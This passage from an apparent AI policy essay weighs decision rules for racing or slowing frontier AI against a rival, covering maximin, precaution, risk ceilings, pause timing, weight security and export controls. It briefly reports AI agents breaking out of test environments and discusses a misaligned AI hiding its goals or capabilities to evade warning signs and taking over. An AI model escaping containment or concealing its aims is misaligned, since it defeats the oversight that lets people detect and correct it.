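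Kavka and Lackey reached opposite conclusions partly because Kavka's lesser disaster was foreign domination, while Lackey's was a nuclear attack. Lackey's figure of fifteen is therefore not a severity ratio for foreign rule. He counted casualties and treated nuclear blackmail as a secondary effect, which he discussed elsewhere. Kavka and the political scientist Russell Hardin criticised Lackey's argument in 1983, and he answered them in *Disarmament Revisited* (1983).

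Still, Lackey's method is better suited to AI. A lower bound of fifteen on the ratio, rather than an exact figure, was enough for him to show how unlikely the graver disaster would have to be. An official who is sure that extinction is at least five times as bad as losing to China knows more than the person in Kavka's problem, and she would ignore that knowledge if she gave both disasters equal weight.

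*Immoral Risks* also raises an objection that applies to all four rules. By Lackey's count, the countries that practised nuclear deterrence had 33% of the world's population, but nuclear war threatened everyone else too. People outside those countries could not impose a comparable risk in return, which makes the risk unfair on one theory of fairness. An AI race between two countries puts people elsewhere in the same position. A government that weighs only its own citizens' losses can wrong those people even if it follows one of the four rules correctly.

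### When should a government plan for the worst?

Some legal scholars recommend maximin for AI. Tokson argues that when a new technology poses a real but unmeasurable risk of catastrophe, governments should choose the policy with the best worst case, and that AI is a prime example. He does not consider state 3, in which a rival keeps racing.

Cass Sunstein's *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* sets out more carefully the conditions for using the rule, with an example borrowed from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. If you choose A, you will either receive $100 or be shot, and if you choose B, you will receive either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, B is clearly the sensible choice.

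B is sensible because the example meets three conditions that the philosopher John Rawls gave for maximin:

- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities.
- The chooser cares little about gaining more than the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other option could lead to an outcome that she could hardly accept.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, so that people cannot justify a precaution by inventing a disaster.

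A slowdown that the rival might ignore fails the second condition, because it does not guarantee a tolerable minimum. A slowdown under an agreement that both sides could verify would meet that condition much better, because the worst realistic outcome might then be losing the race to a rival that had also been careful, which most people would accept more readily than extinction.

Sunstein discusses four objections to maximin. One is that the rule is trivial, since everybody would pay a dollar to remove a possible catastrophe. But real precautions cost far more, and he warns that removing AI's worst cases would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A second objection, which economists raised against Rawls, is that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow the rule. Sunstein rejects this objection because it assumes the chooser knows the odds.

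The third objection is that Knightian uncertainty doesn't exist. Milton Friedman thought we could treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, since their choices reveal those probabilities. Sunstein replies that someone could also calculate probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but this does not show that the dogs know the odds. He doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

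He finds the last objection the strongest. Pure uncertainty is rare, because officials can usually say at least that a probability lies between, for example, 1% and 5%. In the choice between racing and slowing, expected value favours slowing whenever state 1 is more than a tenth as likely as state 2. An official who puts the probability of state 1 between 5% and 30%, and that of state 2 at no more than 45%, can choose slowing without narrowing either range, because 5% is more than a tenth of 45%. Robust decision making extends this approach by testing policies against many scenarios.

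Maximin can also use up a government's resources. Sunstein imagines a society that faces a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many lesser but still very bad hazards, some with a 90% chance of happening. If it spends everything on preventing the first few catastrophes, it will have nothing left for the hazards that are very likely to happen.

He himself advises asking how much worse the worst case is under one option than under the other, and how much would be lost by choosing the cautious option. If the worst cases differ greatly and the loss from caution is modest, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, for AI as for pandemics, even if some turn out to be unnecessary.

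### Why precaution can point both ways

Lawyers usually discuss this kind of caution as the *precautionary principle*, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious harm. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that this is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They note that experts have not agreed on the size of that risk, but they think its possible scale makes inaction indefensible.

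Sunstein, in *Paralyzing Principle*, accepts that it makes sense to spend money guarding against a small chance of complete disaster. But he argues that risks lie on all sides, so a government that tried to take precautions against every one could neither act nor refrain from acting. Baum (2014) describes a similar dilemma for technologies, including advanced AI, that might either greatly improve life or destroy civilisation. In his version, people who decline the technology forgo its benefits. Competition with a rival makes the dilemma worse, because declining can also lead to disaster.

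Adding a fourth state to the table shows how serious this is.

| State of the world | Race | Slow down |
|---|---|---|
| 4. We could control advanced AI, but a less careful rival overtakes us and could not | 0 | −100 |

Maximin still gives a tie, and minimax regret now does too, because each option has a regret of 100 in some state. Someone who wants only to prevent extinction could cite state 1 as a reason to slow down or state 4 as a reason to race, and could call either the precautionary choice.

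Expected value still favors slowing if the probability of state 1 is greater than the probability of state 4 plus a tenth of the probability of state 2. Most of the argument is then about whether our own recklessness or the rival's is more likely to cause a catastrophe. An international duty like the one Druzin and colleagues describe would make state 4 less likely, but only if the rival obeyed it.

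Philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to define the precautionary principle in a defensible way. Stefánsson (2018) proves in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* that two plausible versions are difficult to reconcile with accepting any tradeoff between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Martin Peterson had proved similar results earlier, and some defenders replied that the principle was meant for cases of deep uncertainty, where his proofs did not apply. Stewart shows in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* that those proofs can be extended to such cases.

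### Ambiguity aversion

Many people prefer known odds to unknown ones, a preference economists call *ambiguity aversion*. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. People offered a prize for drawing a red ball tend to choose the first urn, and they tend to choose it again if the prize is for black. No single belief about the second urn can explain both choices, since red and black cannot both have a chance of less than half.

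Gilboa and Schmeidler modelled a decision maker who considers a set of probability distributions instead of one. She calculates each option's expected value under every distribution and picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. This rule is the same as maximizing expected value if the set contains one distribution, and the same as maximin if it contains every possible distribution. To allow for this behaviour, they weakened the independence axiom so that it covers only mixtures with an option that has the same outcome in every state.

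In the model, either racing or slowing can be the better choice. The table gives two cases. In both, state 3 has a 5% chance and state 2 has whatever probability remains. In the first case, state 4 is impossible and the chance of state 1 is between 1% and 15%. In the second, the chance of state 1 is exactly 10% and the chance of state 4 is between 0% and 3%.

| What is uncertain | Race: value at midpoint | Race: lowest value | Slow: value at midpoint | Slow: lowest value |
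|---|---|---|---|---|
| How hard AI is to control | −13 | −20 | −13.7 | −14.4 |
| How dangerous the rival would be | −15 | −15 | −14.9 | −16.2 |

In the first case, the midpoint of the range narrowly favours racing, but an ambiguity-averse government would slow down. In the second, the midpoint narrowly favours slowing, but the same government would race. In both cases it avoids the option whose danger is less predictable. People who know a lot about Chinese AI and little about alignment may therefore lean towards slowing, and people with the opposite expertise may lean towards racing, even if they share the same values.

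The economist Truman Bewley proposed keeping the current policy unless an alternative is better under every distribution in the set. In both cases above, some distributions favour racing and others favour slowing, so a government would continue whichever it was already doing. The rule may describe how governments behave, but it is hard to defend as a way of choosing between two catastrophes, because the choice depends on which policy came first.

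Ambiguity aversion is most useful as a check. If an option is better even at the unfavourable end of the range of possible probabilities, the uncertainty doesn't affect the choice. If the better option changes within the range, a government should find out which assumption changes it before treating a dislike of unknown odds as a reason to act.

### Compton's three in a million

Sunstein cites experiments in which people chose how a society should distribute its goods. Most wanted the highest average, as long as nobody fell below a decent minimum. A government could similarly set a maximum acceptable risk of extinction and choose freely among policies that stay below it.

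The most famous limit of this kind comes from the Manhattan Project. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could set off a runaway fusion reaction in the air. J. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. According to Buck, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, but calculations had put it slightly lower.

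The story is relevant to AI because Compton was also comparing extinction with defeat. In Buck's account, he said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Taken literally, this rules out any risk of extinction, but a limit of three in a million permits a small one. If stopping the project had raised the chance of Nazi domination by 1 percentage point, the limit would imply that extinction was about 3,300 times as bad as Nazi domination.

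There are good reasons to doubt the account. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that the physicists' report on the question contained no estimate of the probability and no basis for deriving one. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe had written in the 1970s that ignition was impossible, not a matter of probabilities. In a 1991 interview that Horgan (2015) published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe suggested that Compton had never seen the calculations and kept worrying. Reports of the number also differ, with Horgan giving one in three million, about nine times stricter than the figure Buck printed.

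Kent nevertheless thinks Compton probably said something of the kind, because Compton apparently never corrected an article that made him seem to have gambled with the world. If so, the story is evidence of what a senior scientist considered acceptable in wartime, but it does not show that anyone had measured the risk.

### What happened when physicists set limits

Later physicists did calculate such limits but, according to Kent, misread them. Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, two groups studied whether it might produce "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert the planet into strange matter. Both groups had theoretical reasons to think this would not happen. They also argued from observation, since the Moon and the stars have survived similar collisions caused by cosmic rays.

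One group calculated that the risk over the collider's ten-year life was below one in 50 million, and concluded that the machine could run safely for 500 million years. But 500 million years is 50 million ten-year runs, so the calculation was consistent with a high chance of destroying the Earth in that time. Even for a single run, a bound of one in 50 million allowed for up to 120 expected deaths. The other group first described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it.

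These figures were upper bounds, so the true risk could have been far lower. They also depended on the physics being right. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) cites the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. Scientists at Los Alamos had left the reactions of one form of lithium out of their model, and those reactions made the explosion far larger than predicted. Suppose a safety argument gives a risk of one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure.

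### Limits for AI

Proposed limits on AI risk vary widely. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, starts from commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident in 10 million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that might threaten the species. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside give 0.001% per century as an example of a negligible existential risk, which is equivalent to one in 10 million per year.

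Kent's argument leads to a far stricter standard. He asked what risk of global catastrophe would be consistent with existing rules that protect the public from radiation, and arrived at about one in a million billion per year, even with no value placed on future generations. Economists who weigh the risk against AI's benefits accept far more. Under middling assumptions, the tolerable one-off risk is 4.9% in Jones's model and 0.28% in Growiec and Prettner's.

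These figures differ mainly in what each author compares the risk with. Price and Kent start from what people accept in other activities. Lackey did the same for deterrence, calculating that a nuclear winter could kill as many people outside the United States as American drivers would kill in 10,000 years. Such comparisons are useful for showing that society applies a double standard. But they leave out the risk that a rival could take over the world if a country holds back, which doesn't arise when an airline grounds its planes.

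Price mainly argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more certain people should be before they dismiss it, and he criticises the journal *Nature* for calling talk of existential risk from AI fearmongering. He is right that a 1% chance of extinction deserves serious attention, but it doesn't follow that a government should accept any other danger to get the risk below one in 10 million. By the same principle, the government has to take seriously a small chance that a rival's rule would be permanent.

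No developer could show today that its most advanced systems meet a limit of one in 10 million. The median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%, which is 500,000 times higher, and the chance of a mistake in the safety argument would alone exceed the limit. In practice, the limit would ban advanced AI until the science improved.

If one country adopted that ban alone and the less careful rival carried on until it built the technology, the total risk in the worked example would rise from 11.5% to 20%, even though the first country's laboratories would have met the limit. A government that acts alone should therefore set its limit on the total risk, including the risk from whatever its policy leads the rival to do. A limit on each country's own systems makes more sense in an agreement that binds both.

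Kent also wanted people to agree on acceptable limits well before an experiment, and to have experts with no stake in it check whether those limits hold. NASA's managers told the inquiry into the *Challenger* disaster that they aimed for a failure risk of one in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about one in 100. A company or government trying to win an AI race has at least as strong a motive as NASA's managers had to believe the lower of two risk estimates.

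## Should a regulator act now or wait to learn?

The rules discussed so far treat racing or slowing as a choice that a government makes once. A government can also carry on, collect evidence and decide later. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, worked out when waiting is worthwhile. For example, a government that decides not to dam a valley this year can still build the dam next year, but it can't restore the valley after flooding it. If people may soon learn more about the valley's value, waiting has an extra benefit, which economists call *option value*. This benefit can justify waiting even if the dam looks slightly better on present estimates.

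Option value favours whichever choice a government can undo, and both sides of the AI policy debate can appeal to it. Extinction is permanent, which is a reason to slow down until the evidence is in. But there is also a reason to keep going, because a country can slow down later but may never regain a lost lead.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose a slowdown does 1 unit of harm and a catastrophe does 10, and there is a 20% chance that AI poses a real hazard, which a slowdown would prevent. (With a severity ratio of 10, 1 unit is as bad as certain strategic loss, so this slowdown does a lot of harm.) The expected harm is 0.2 × 10 = 2 from racing and 1 from slowing now.

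The government could also carry on and slow down only after a reliable warning. Let *q* be the chance that a real hazard strikes before the warning does. Waiting then costs

0.2 × [10*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*)] = 0.2 + 1.8*q*

If *q* is 10%, the loss from waiting is 0.38, much less than the loss from slowing now. If *q* is 60%, the loss from waiting is 1.28. Waiting is better only if *q* is below about 44%.

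That limit depends on how likely the hazard is and how much is lost by slowing down. The table gives the highest *q* at which waiting is still better than slowing down now.

| Chance that the hazard is real | Slowdown costs 1 | Slowdown costs 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Waiting is always better | 49% |
| 20% | 44% | 10% |
| 50% | 11% | 3% |

If a slowdown does little harm, the government gains little by delaying it, so it should wait only if it is very confident that a warning will come in time. False alarms also make waiting less attractive. If the warning sounded in a quarter of the cases where AI was safe, the loss from waiting would rise by 0.2, and the limit of 44% would fall to 33%.

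A fourth policy is to slow down now and speed up again if the hazard turns out not to be real. If 30% of the slowdown's cost has been incurred by the time the evidence arrives, this policy costs 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.44, and waiting is better only if *q* is below 13%.

The policy depends on the country being able to recover lost ground, the government actually lifting the restriction, and evidence arriving as quickly during a slowdown as without one. The last condition is doubtful, because researchers learn about dangerous systems partly by building more capable ones. Whether the country can recover depends on how much it slows down. By the earlier estimates, a full pause would use up a six-month American lead in 7.5 to 12 months, while at half speed the lead would last at least 20 months. A mild slowdown therefore keeps both choices open for longer.

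### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

If superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, waiting also means that more people die before those cures arrive. About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how long people alive today should want to wait if they care only about the length and quality of their own lives. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

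In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. A successful launch would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. An immediate launch with a chance *x* of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

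Launching later is usually an option, so Bostrom next lets safety research reduce the risk over time. Waiting another year is worthwhile roughly if it lowers the risk by more than the share of people who would die that year and would otherwise have benefited. If people have 40 years left on average, 2.5% die each year. If the risk starts at 20% and research cuts it by a tenth each year, the first year lowers it by about 2 percentage points. The expected share of people who die that year and miss the benefits is also about 2%, since 2.5% die and a launch would have had an 80% chance of success. The best delay is therefore short, at eight months. If the risk starts at 5%, a year of research lowers it by only half a point, so launching at once is better.

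Bostrom's two-phase model drops the assumption of steady progress. The first phase lasts until AGI exists, and the second is a deliberate pause before its release. Researchers can study only weaker systems in the first phase, but in the second they can test AGI itself and use it to speed up their work. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and research cuts the risk at a rate of 5% a year until it arrives. The rate then jumps to 70% a year for almost four months, drops to 25% for a year, and later falls to 5% and finally 2%.

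The table shows some of the delays Bostrom finds. The last column covers only the pause after AGI exists, with later years discounted at 3% and life assumed to be better after a successful launch.

| Risk at the start | Steady progress, 10% a year | Steady progress, 50% a year | Two-phase model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None |
| 5% | None | 7 months | 4 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 9 months |
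| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 2.2 years |

Many of the best pauses in the two-phase model last 1.3 years because the fast progress ends then. If people could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, it would often be best to hurry there and pause afterwards, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With a 20% starting risk in the same scenario, the best choice is to skip the five-year approach and pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by 3.7 years.

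Ordinary mortality also affects the answer. If AGI-level systems made the world dangerous enough to double the death rate, the best pauses would be shorter. If doctors learned to slow ageing without superintelligence, people could wait much longer.

Bostrom's model doesn't include a rival, but its main cost, the deaths that occur during a delay, belongs in the break-even test as part of *c*. On his basic assumptions, a six-month delay has to lower extinction risk by about 1.2 percentage points to make up for those deaths if the risk starts at 5%, and by about 0.7 points if it starts at 45%. Earlier estimates of what six months could achieve ranged from 0 to 1.4 points in the first case and from 0 to 13 in the second. These deaths can therefore determine whether a delay is worthwhile for someone who thinks the risk is low, but they matter much less to someone who expects a takeover and thinks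 early safety work would help a lot.

A rival makes "swift to harbor" harder to follow. The plan works only if the developer that gets there first is far enough ahead to stop, and Bostrom notes that the current leader, whoever it is, is ahead by only a few months. A country that rushed through the first phase and found its rival close behind would have taken the extra risk without getting the pause.

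### Objections to the timing model

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out everyone not yet born, even though Bostrom spent years arguing that they matter enormously. He also doubts that Bostrom's calculation reflects what living people want. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticizes Bostrom for never mentioning consent.

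Bostrom answered similar criticism when he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong. Jan Kulveit pointed out that people care about things other than their own years of healthy life, such as their children's happiness or the world not ending. Oliver Habryka argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the view as a complete ethics but thinks it could form part of one. He added that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible future people. Habryka accepted that people care less about future generations, but said this is very different from not minding if humanity dies out.

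Habryka's distinction greatly changes the numbers. If later generations together count for ten times as much as people alive today, and a delay does them no harm, a six-month delay has to achieve only about 0.1 points instead of 1.2. Most of the objections also favour longer delays. One commenter objected that Bostrom had left out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. That objection doesn't necessarily favour a longer delay, but it is a reason to care about who launches superintelligence as well as when.

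Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do more harm than good. Pausing too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause later, when it would help. An exemption for national security could move the work from companies to the military, with less oversight. Enforcement might require a powerful control apparatus, and a temporary ban could become permanent. He is least worried about a leading developer pausing to use its lead for safety work, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer than it should, and a tightly enforced global ban would be the most likely to become permanent.

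He puts no probabilities on these failures, so the list does not show that a pause is a bad idea on balance, but the failures are reasons for a government to include in any restriction an end date or a condition for lifting it.

### Testing policies against many futures

Bostrom's tables each give the best delay for one set of assumptions, and a government does not know which set is true. Researchers at RAND developed *robust decision making* for problems like this. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe it as running the usual analysis backwards. Instead of forecasting the future and choosing the best policy for it, analysts start with a policy and ask where it would fail. The method has five steps:

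1. List the policies under discussion.
2. Simulate each policy in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different set of assumptions.
3. Measure each policy's regret in each future against the best policy on the list.
4. Find out what the futures in which a policy does badly have in common.
5. Use those conditions to improve the policy, often by adding a trigger that changes it when a warning sign appears, and run the test again.

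We can build a small version from the earlier example. The hazard's probability is 5%, 20% or 50%, *q* is 10% or 60%, and the slowdown's cost is 0.25, 1 or 3, which gives 18 possible futures. As before, a government that slows down and later lifts the restriction avoids 70% of the slowdown's cost.

| Policy | Futures in which it is best | Largest regret | Where it does worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race on regardless | 0 | 4.8 | Hazard likely, slowdown cheap |
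| Slow now and stay slow | 0 | 2.8 | Hazard unlikely, slowdown costly |
| Wait for a warning, then slow | 8 | 2.9 | Hazard likely, slowdown cheap, warning late |
| Slow now, speed up if the evidence is reassuring | 10 | 0.8 | Hazard unlikely, slowdown costly, warning early |

Staying slow and waiting have almost the same largest regret, but they fail in opposite conditions. The last policy also starts slow but adds a trigger for lifting the restriction, which removes most of the regret of staying slow. If 70% of the slowdown's cost came before the evidence arrived, the last policy's largest regret would rise to 2.0, still the lowest of the four. If lifting the restriction recovered nothing, the policy would be no better than staying slow. It would therefore be most useful for this government to find out how much of a slowdown it could reverse.

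A full study would use a far more detailed model. In climate policy, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares policies across several models of how the climate and the economy interact. It averages over the uncertain parameters within each model, but assigns no probabilities to the models themselves and chooses a policy by minimax regret. As the title indicates, that policy cuts emissions faster. Uncertainty about which model is right was a reason to do more in that case, but the same may not hold for AI.

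Several researchers want governments to use these methods on AI. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends robust decision making because, without it, people tend either to disagree about the assumptions and do nothing, or to agree on a plan that fails when the future turns out differently.

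AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes a simpler test, which is to check a policy against one detailed written scenario. Its example is a law that makes AI developers strictly liable for the harm they cause. In a scenario where a misaligned AI takes over, the law might stop some risky releases early on, but it does little at the decisive moment because nobody would be left to sue. In a scenario where criminals misuse AI, the courts survive and liability could work well. Checking one scenario can reveal a weakness like this, but it cannot show in how many other futures the law would have the same weakness.

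### Rules that change with the evidence

Regulators already write some rules that they expect to revise, which Wiener calls planned adaptive regulation. Some American agencies review the science behind a standard every five or ten years, and regulators can license a new drug for a small group and widen access as evidence comes in. He thinks the approach works best when officials expect to learn a lot, because monitoring costs money and rule changes make it harder for companies to invest. Officials can expect to learn a lot about AI, but a five-year review would be far too slow, since several generations of models would appear between reviews.

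*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) applies option value to AI. Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well if the need becomes clear. Governments would collect reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, test models and hire experts. Building this capacity takes years, so they want governments to start before anyone knows whether it will be needed. They call the plan radical because they want governments to spend an "almost unlimited" amount of money and effort on it. If AI may change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, they argue, a measure with even a 5% chance of helping would be worth its cost.

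In the worked example, such preparation helps by lowering *q*, the chance that the hazard comes before the warning. If better testing and reporting cut *q* from 60% to 30%, the loss from waiting falls from 1.28 to 0.74, which is less than the loss from slowing now. Better information can therefore make waiting the better choice for a government that would otherwise do better to slow now.

Winter and Bullock oppose restricting AI first and relaxing the rules later, mainly because regulation tends to outlast its purpose and governments are bad at predicting technology. Their example is SB 1047, a California bill that the legislature passed in the summer of 2024 and the governor vetoed. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training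 run of its base model. Changing the bill's threshold would have required a new law. Winter and Bullock would therefore let an agency update such definitions. They also suggest *if-then commitments*, rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs.

Slow legislation weakens Winter and Bullock's own plan as well as the alternative. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. If lawmakers would be slow to lift a restriction, they would probably also be slow to impose one after a warning. Emergency powers would be faster, but Winter and Bullock deliberately leave expanding them out of their plan because they fear governments would abuse them. Without some other power to act quickly, a well-informed agency might see the danger coming but be unable to respond. A legislature could address this by passing an if-then rule in advance, so that the debate about whether to act would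 already be over when the warning came.

### Would the warning come in time?

Triggers work only if the danger shows itself early and clearly enough. Some dangers leave evidence, such as AI agents breaking out of test environments, as they did in the summer of 2026, and criminals using AI. But although those incidents led Amodei to ask for a slowdown, they did not move Trump, so even a visible warning may produce no response. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends that governments agree on their "signposts" beforehand, since they otherwise tend to react to whichever risk is getting attention.

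A regulator that waits for warning signs may miss them if an AI system is deceptive. Amodei has said that if a company had AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", everyone in Washington would know. Häggström replies that a misaligned superintelligence might understand its situation well enough to hide its intelligence or its goals, and that today's systems already show the beginnings of such awareness. If so, warning signs could become rarer as the danger grew. A period without them would then be weak evidence of safety, and a policy of slowing down until the evidence is reassuring could end too soon.

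Tests can also be too crude. Bostrom models a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 10% risk passes three such tests 73% of the time, and a system with a 20% risk passes all three 51% of the time, so three passes do little to distinguish them. These tests are better at identifying obviously terrible systems. In one of his scenarios, testing extends the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk, because people launch sooner after good results. Testing raises overall welfare by less than 4% in every scenario, which he attributes partly to his assumption that the tests are weak and infrequent.

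Even a clear warning is of little use if too little time remains to act on it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a country that has to keep risk below a fixed ceiling without losing its lead. A pause succeeds only if it begins before the risk passes the ceiling, lasts long enough to make later development safe, and ends before the rival catches up. In the paper's scenario, researchers would need 35.5 months to learn enough even if the pause began immediately, but the country's lead allows only 12 months. An earlier trigger for the pause would not help in that scenario because the research would still take too long.

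*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) also finds that a leader can pause alone for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. But the model assumes that the follower is six months behind and takes 12 months to catch up, so the result is not independent evidence about the real lead.

If safety research takes longer than a country's lead lasts, the country can't pause to finish it and keep the lead unless its rival stops too. If a few months of work would be enough, a government can usefully set two triggers in advance. One would tighten the slowdown when AI systems show specified dangerous behaviour, and the other would loosen it when the rival comes within a specified distance. The first can be sensitive if slowing down does little harm, since false alarms would then do little harm too. The government also has to decide beforehand what to do if both go off at once. By then the hazard is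 more likely to be real, which favours staying slow. But a rival about to take the lead may run into the same hazard with fewer precautions, so staying slow would help only if the rival were also willing to stop.

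## Which measures lower both risks at once?

A risk-superior move passes the break-even test at any severity ratio, but few measures qualify unconditionally. Most measures clearly lower either extinction-level risk or strategic loss, but lower the other only under certain conditions, such as a country using the time it gains for safety work. They also create new risks, and some conflict with each other.

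### Protecting model weights

A trained AI model is a very long list of numbers, called its *weights*. A thief who copies them can run the model without paying to develop it, and can train away its safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo and colleagues, lists 38 kinds of attack that could be used to steal weights. It also describes five levels of security, and the highest should stop most operations by the most capable states. Companies can give fewer employees access to the weights, keep them on a few isolated machines, and limit how much data may leave those machines. Weights take up far more space than the text a model writes for a customer, so a tight limit on outgoing data makes copying them slow and easier to notice.

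In the worked example, we have an 85% chance of leading, and the risk of catastrophe is 10% if we lead and 20% if the rival does. Suppose a third of the rival's 15% chance of leading comes from stealing our models. If good security prevented the theft, our chance of leading would rise to 90%. The overall risk of catastrophe would fall from 11.5% to 11%, and the chance of strategic loss from 12% to 8%. Both risks fall as long as the rival would be less careful than we would. If we were equally careful, only the chance of strategic loss would fall.

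Isolating a model also slows the people who work on it, so a company could lose some of the lead it is trying to protect. Tight security can shut out independent evaluators too. And if Katzke and Futerman are right, a rival that can no longer steal the technology has more reason to attack it. These drawbacks seem modest next to the benefit, and better security comes closer to a risk-superior move than anything else a country can do alone.

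### Export controls on chips

Export controls lower the chance of strategic loss by limiting a rival's computing power. According to the projections cited earlier, selling China advanced chips would cut the American advantage in new computing power from about tenfold to twofold.

Whether export controls also lower extinction risk depends on what the leader does with a longer lead. Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points on AI Safety* that AI companies can afford costly precautions, such as closer monitoring during training or a delay when something looks risky, only if they are ahead and have some market power. (Mechanize, a technology company, sponsored the post.) But such a company may still prefer to use its lead to develop new products, so export controls do more for safety when domestic rules require companies to use the extra time for precautions.

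The main new risk is to diplomacy. Amodei's September essay combined its call for a slower pace with demands for tighter export controls and a crackdown on Chinese distillation of American models. A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War script". *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) finds that these official attacks were overwhelmingly about how Amodei talked about China and hardly addressed the idea of slowing down.

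In the pause model of Roussel and colleagues, when two equally capable countries are racing and one pauses, the break-even ratio is 3.8 if the rival has a 25% chance of following and 6.3 if it has a 10% chance. If friction over the controls lowered Beijing's chance of following by that much, a later pause would be harder to justify. But the controls would also lengthen the American lead, and in the same model a modest lead lowers the ratio from 9.9 to 5.3 even if the rival never follows. The controls could therefore make a pause either easier or harder to justify.

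In November, Amodei renewed his support for controls by backing three bills in Congress, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exported AI chips to carry a mechanism that shows their location. The mechanism would help catch smugglers now, and inspectors could use it later if the two countries agreed to limit AI.

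### Capping research while deployment continues

A government can restrict the research that makes models more capable and still let companies sell the models they already have. A character in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* points out that even a full pause on training would leave existing chatbots running. Larsen and Dean's cap works this way, and it might barely affect the American lead over China if China depends heavily on copying American models. The cap lowers extinction-level risk if companies use the extra time for safety, and it adds little strategic risk while the lead is large.

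The difficulty is defining what counts as research. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, discuss a related problem in laws that cover any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed one such bill, SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which became much better at mathematics and coding by spending longer on each question. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many leading models at coding, but the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

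Some of their puzzles apply equally to a cap on research. A company may use one model to produce training data for the next, sell a model that keeps learning while customers use it, or have a model search for better designs that its successors then use. In each case the same chips serve both customers and research, or could plausibly appear to, and a company close to its limit would have a strong incentive to label the work as deployment. An inspector would need much more information than the company's electricity use to tell the difference.

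Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate large developers than individual models. Their proposed trigger is a company's total spending, for instance on research or computing power, which is harder to keep below a threshold by training one model more efficiently. A cap on research computing fits that approach because it applies to the whole company. One weakness is that a company could switch its spare chips back to research very quickly. That protects a country whose rival suddenly catches up, but it also means the cap works only under continuous monitoring.

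### Reporting laws and federal testing

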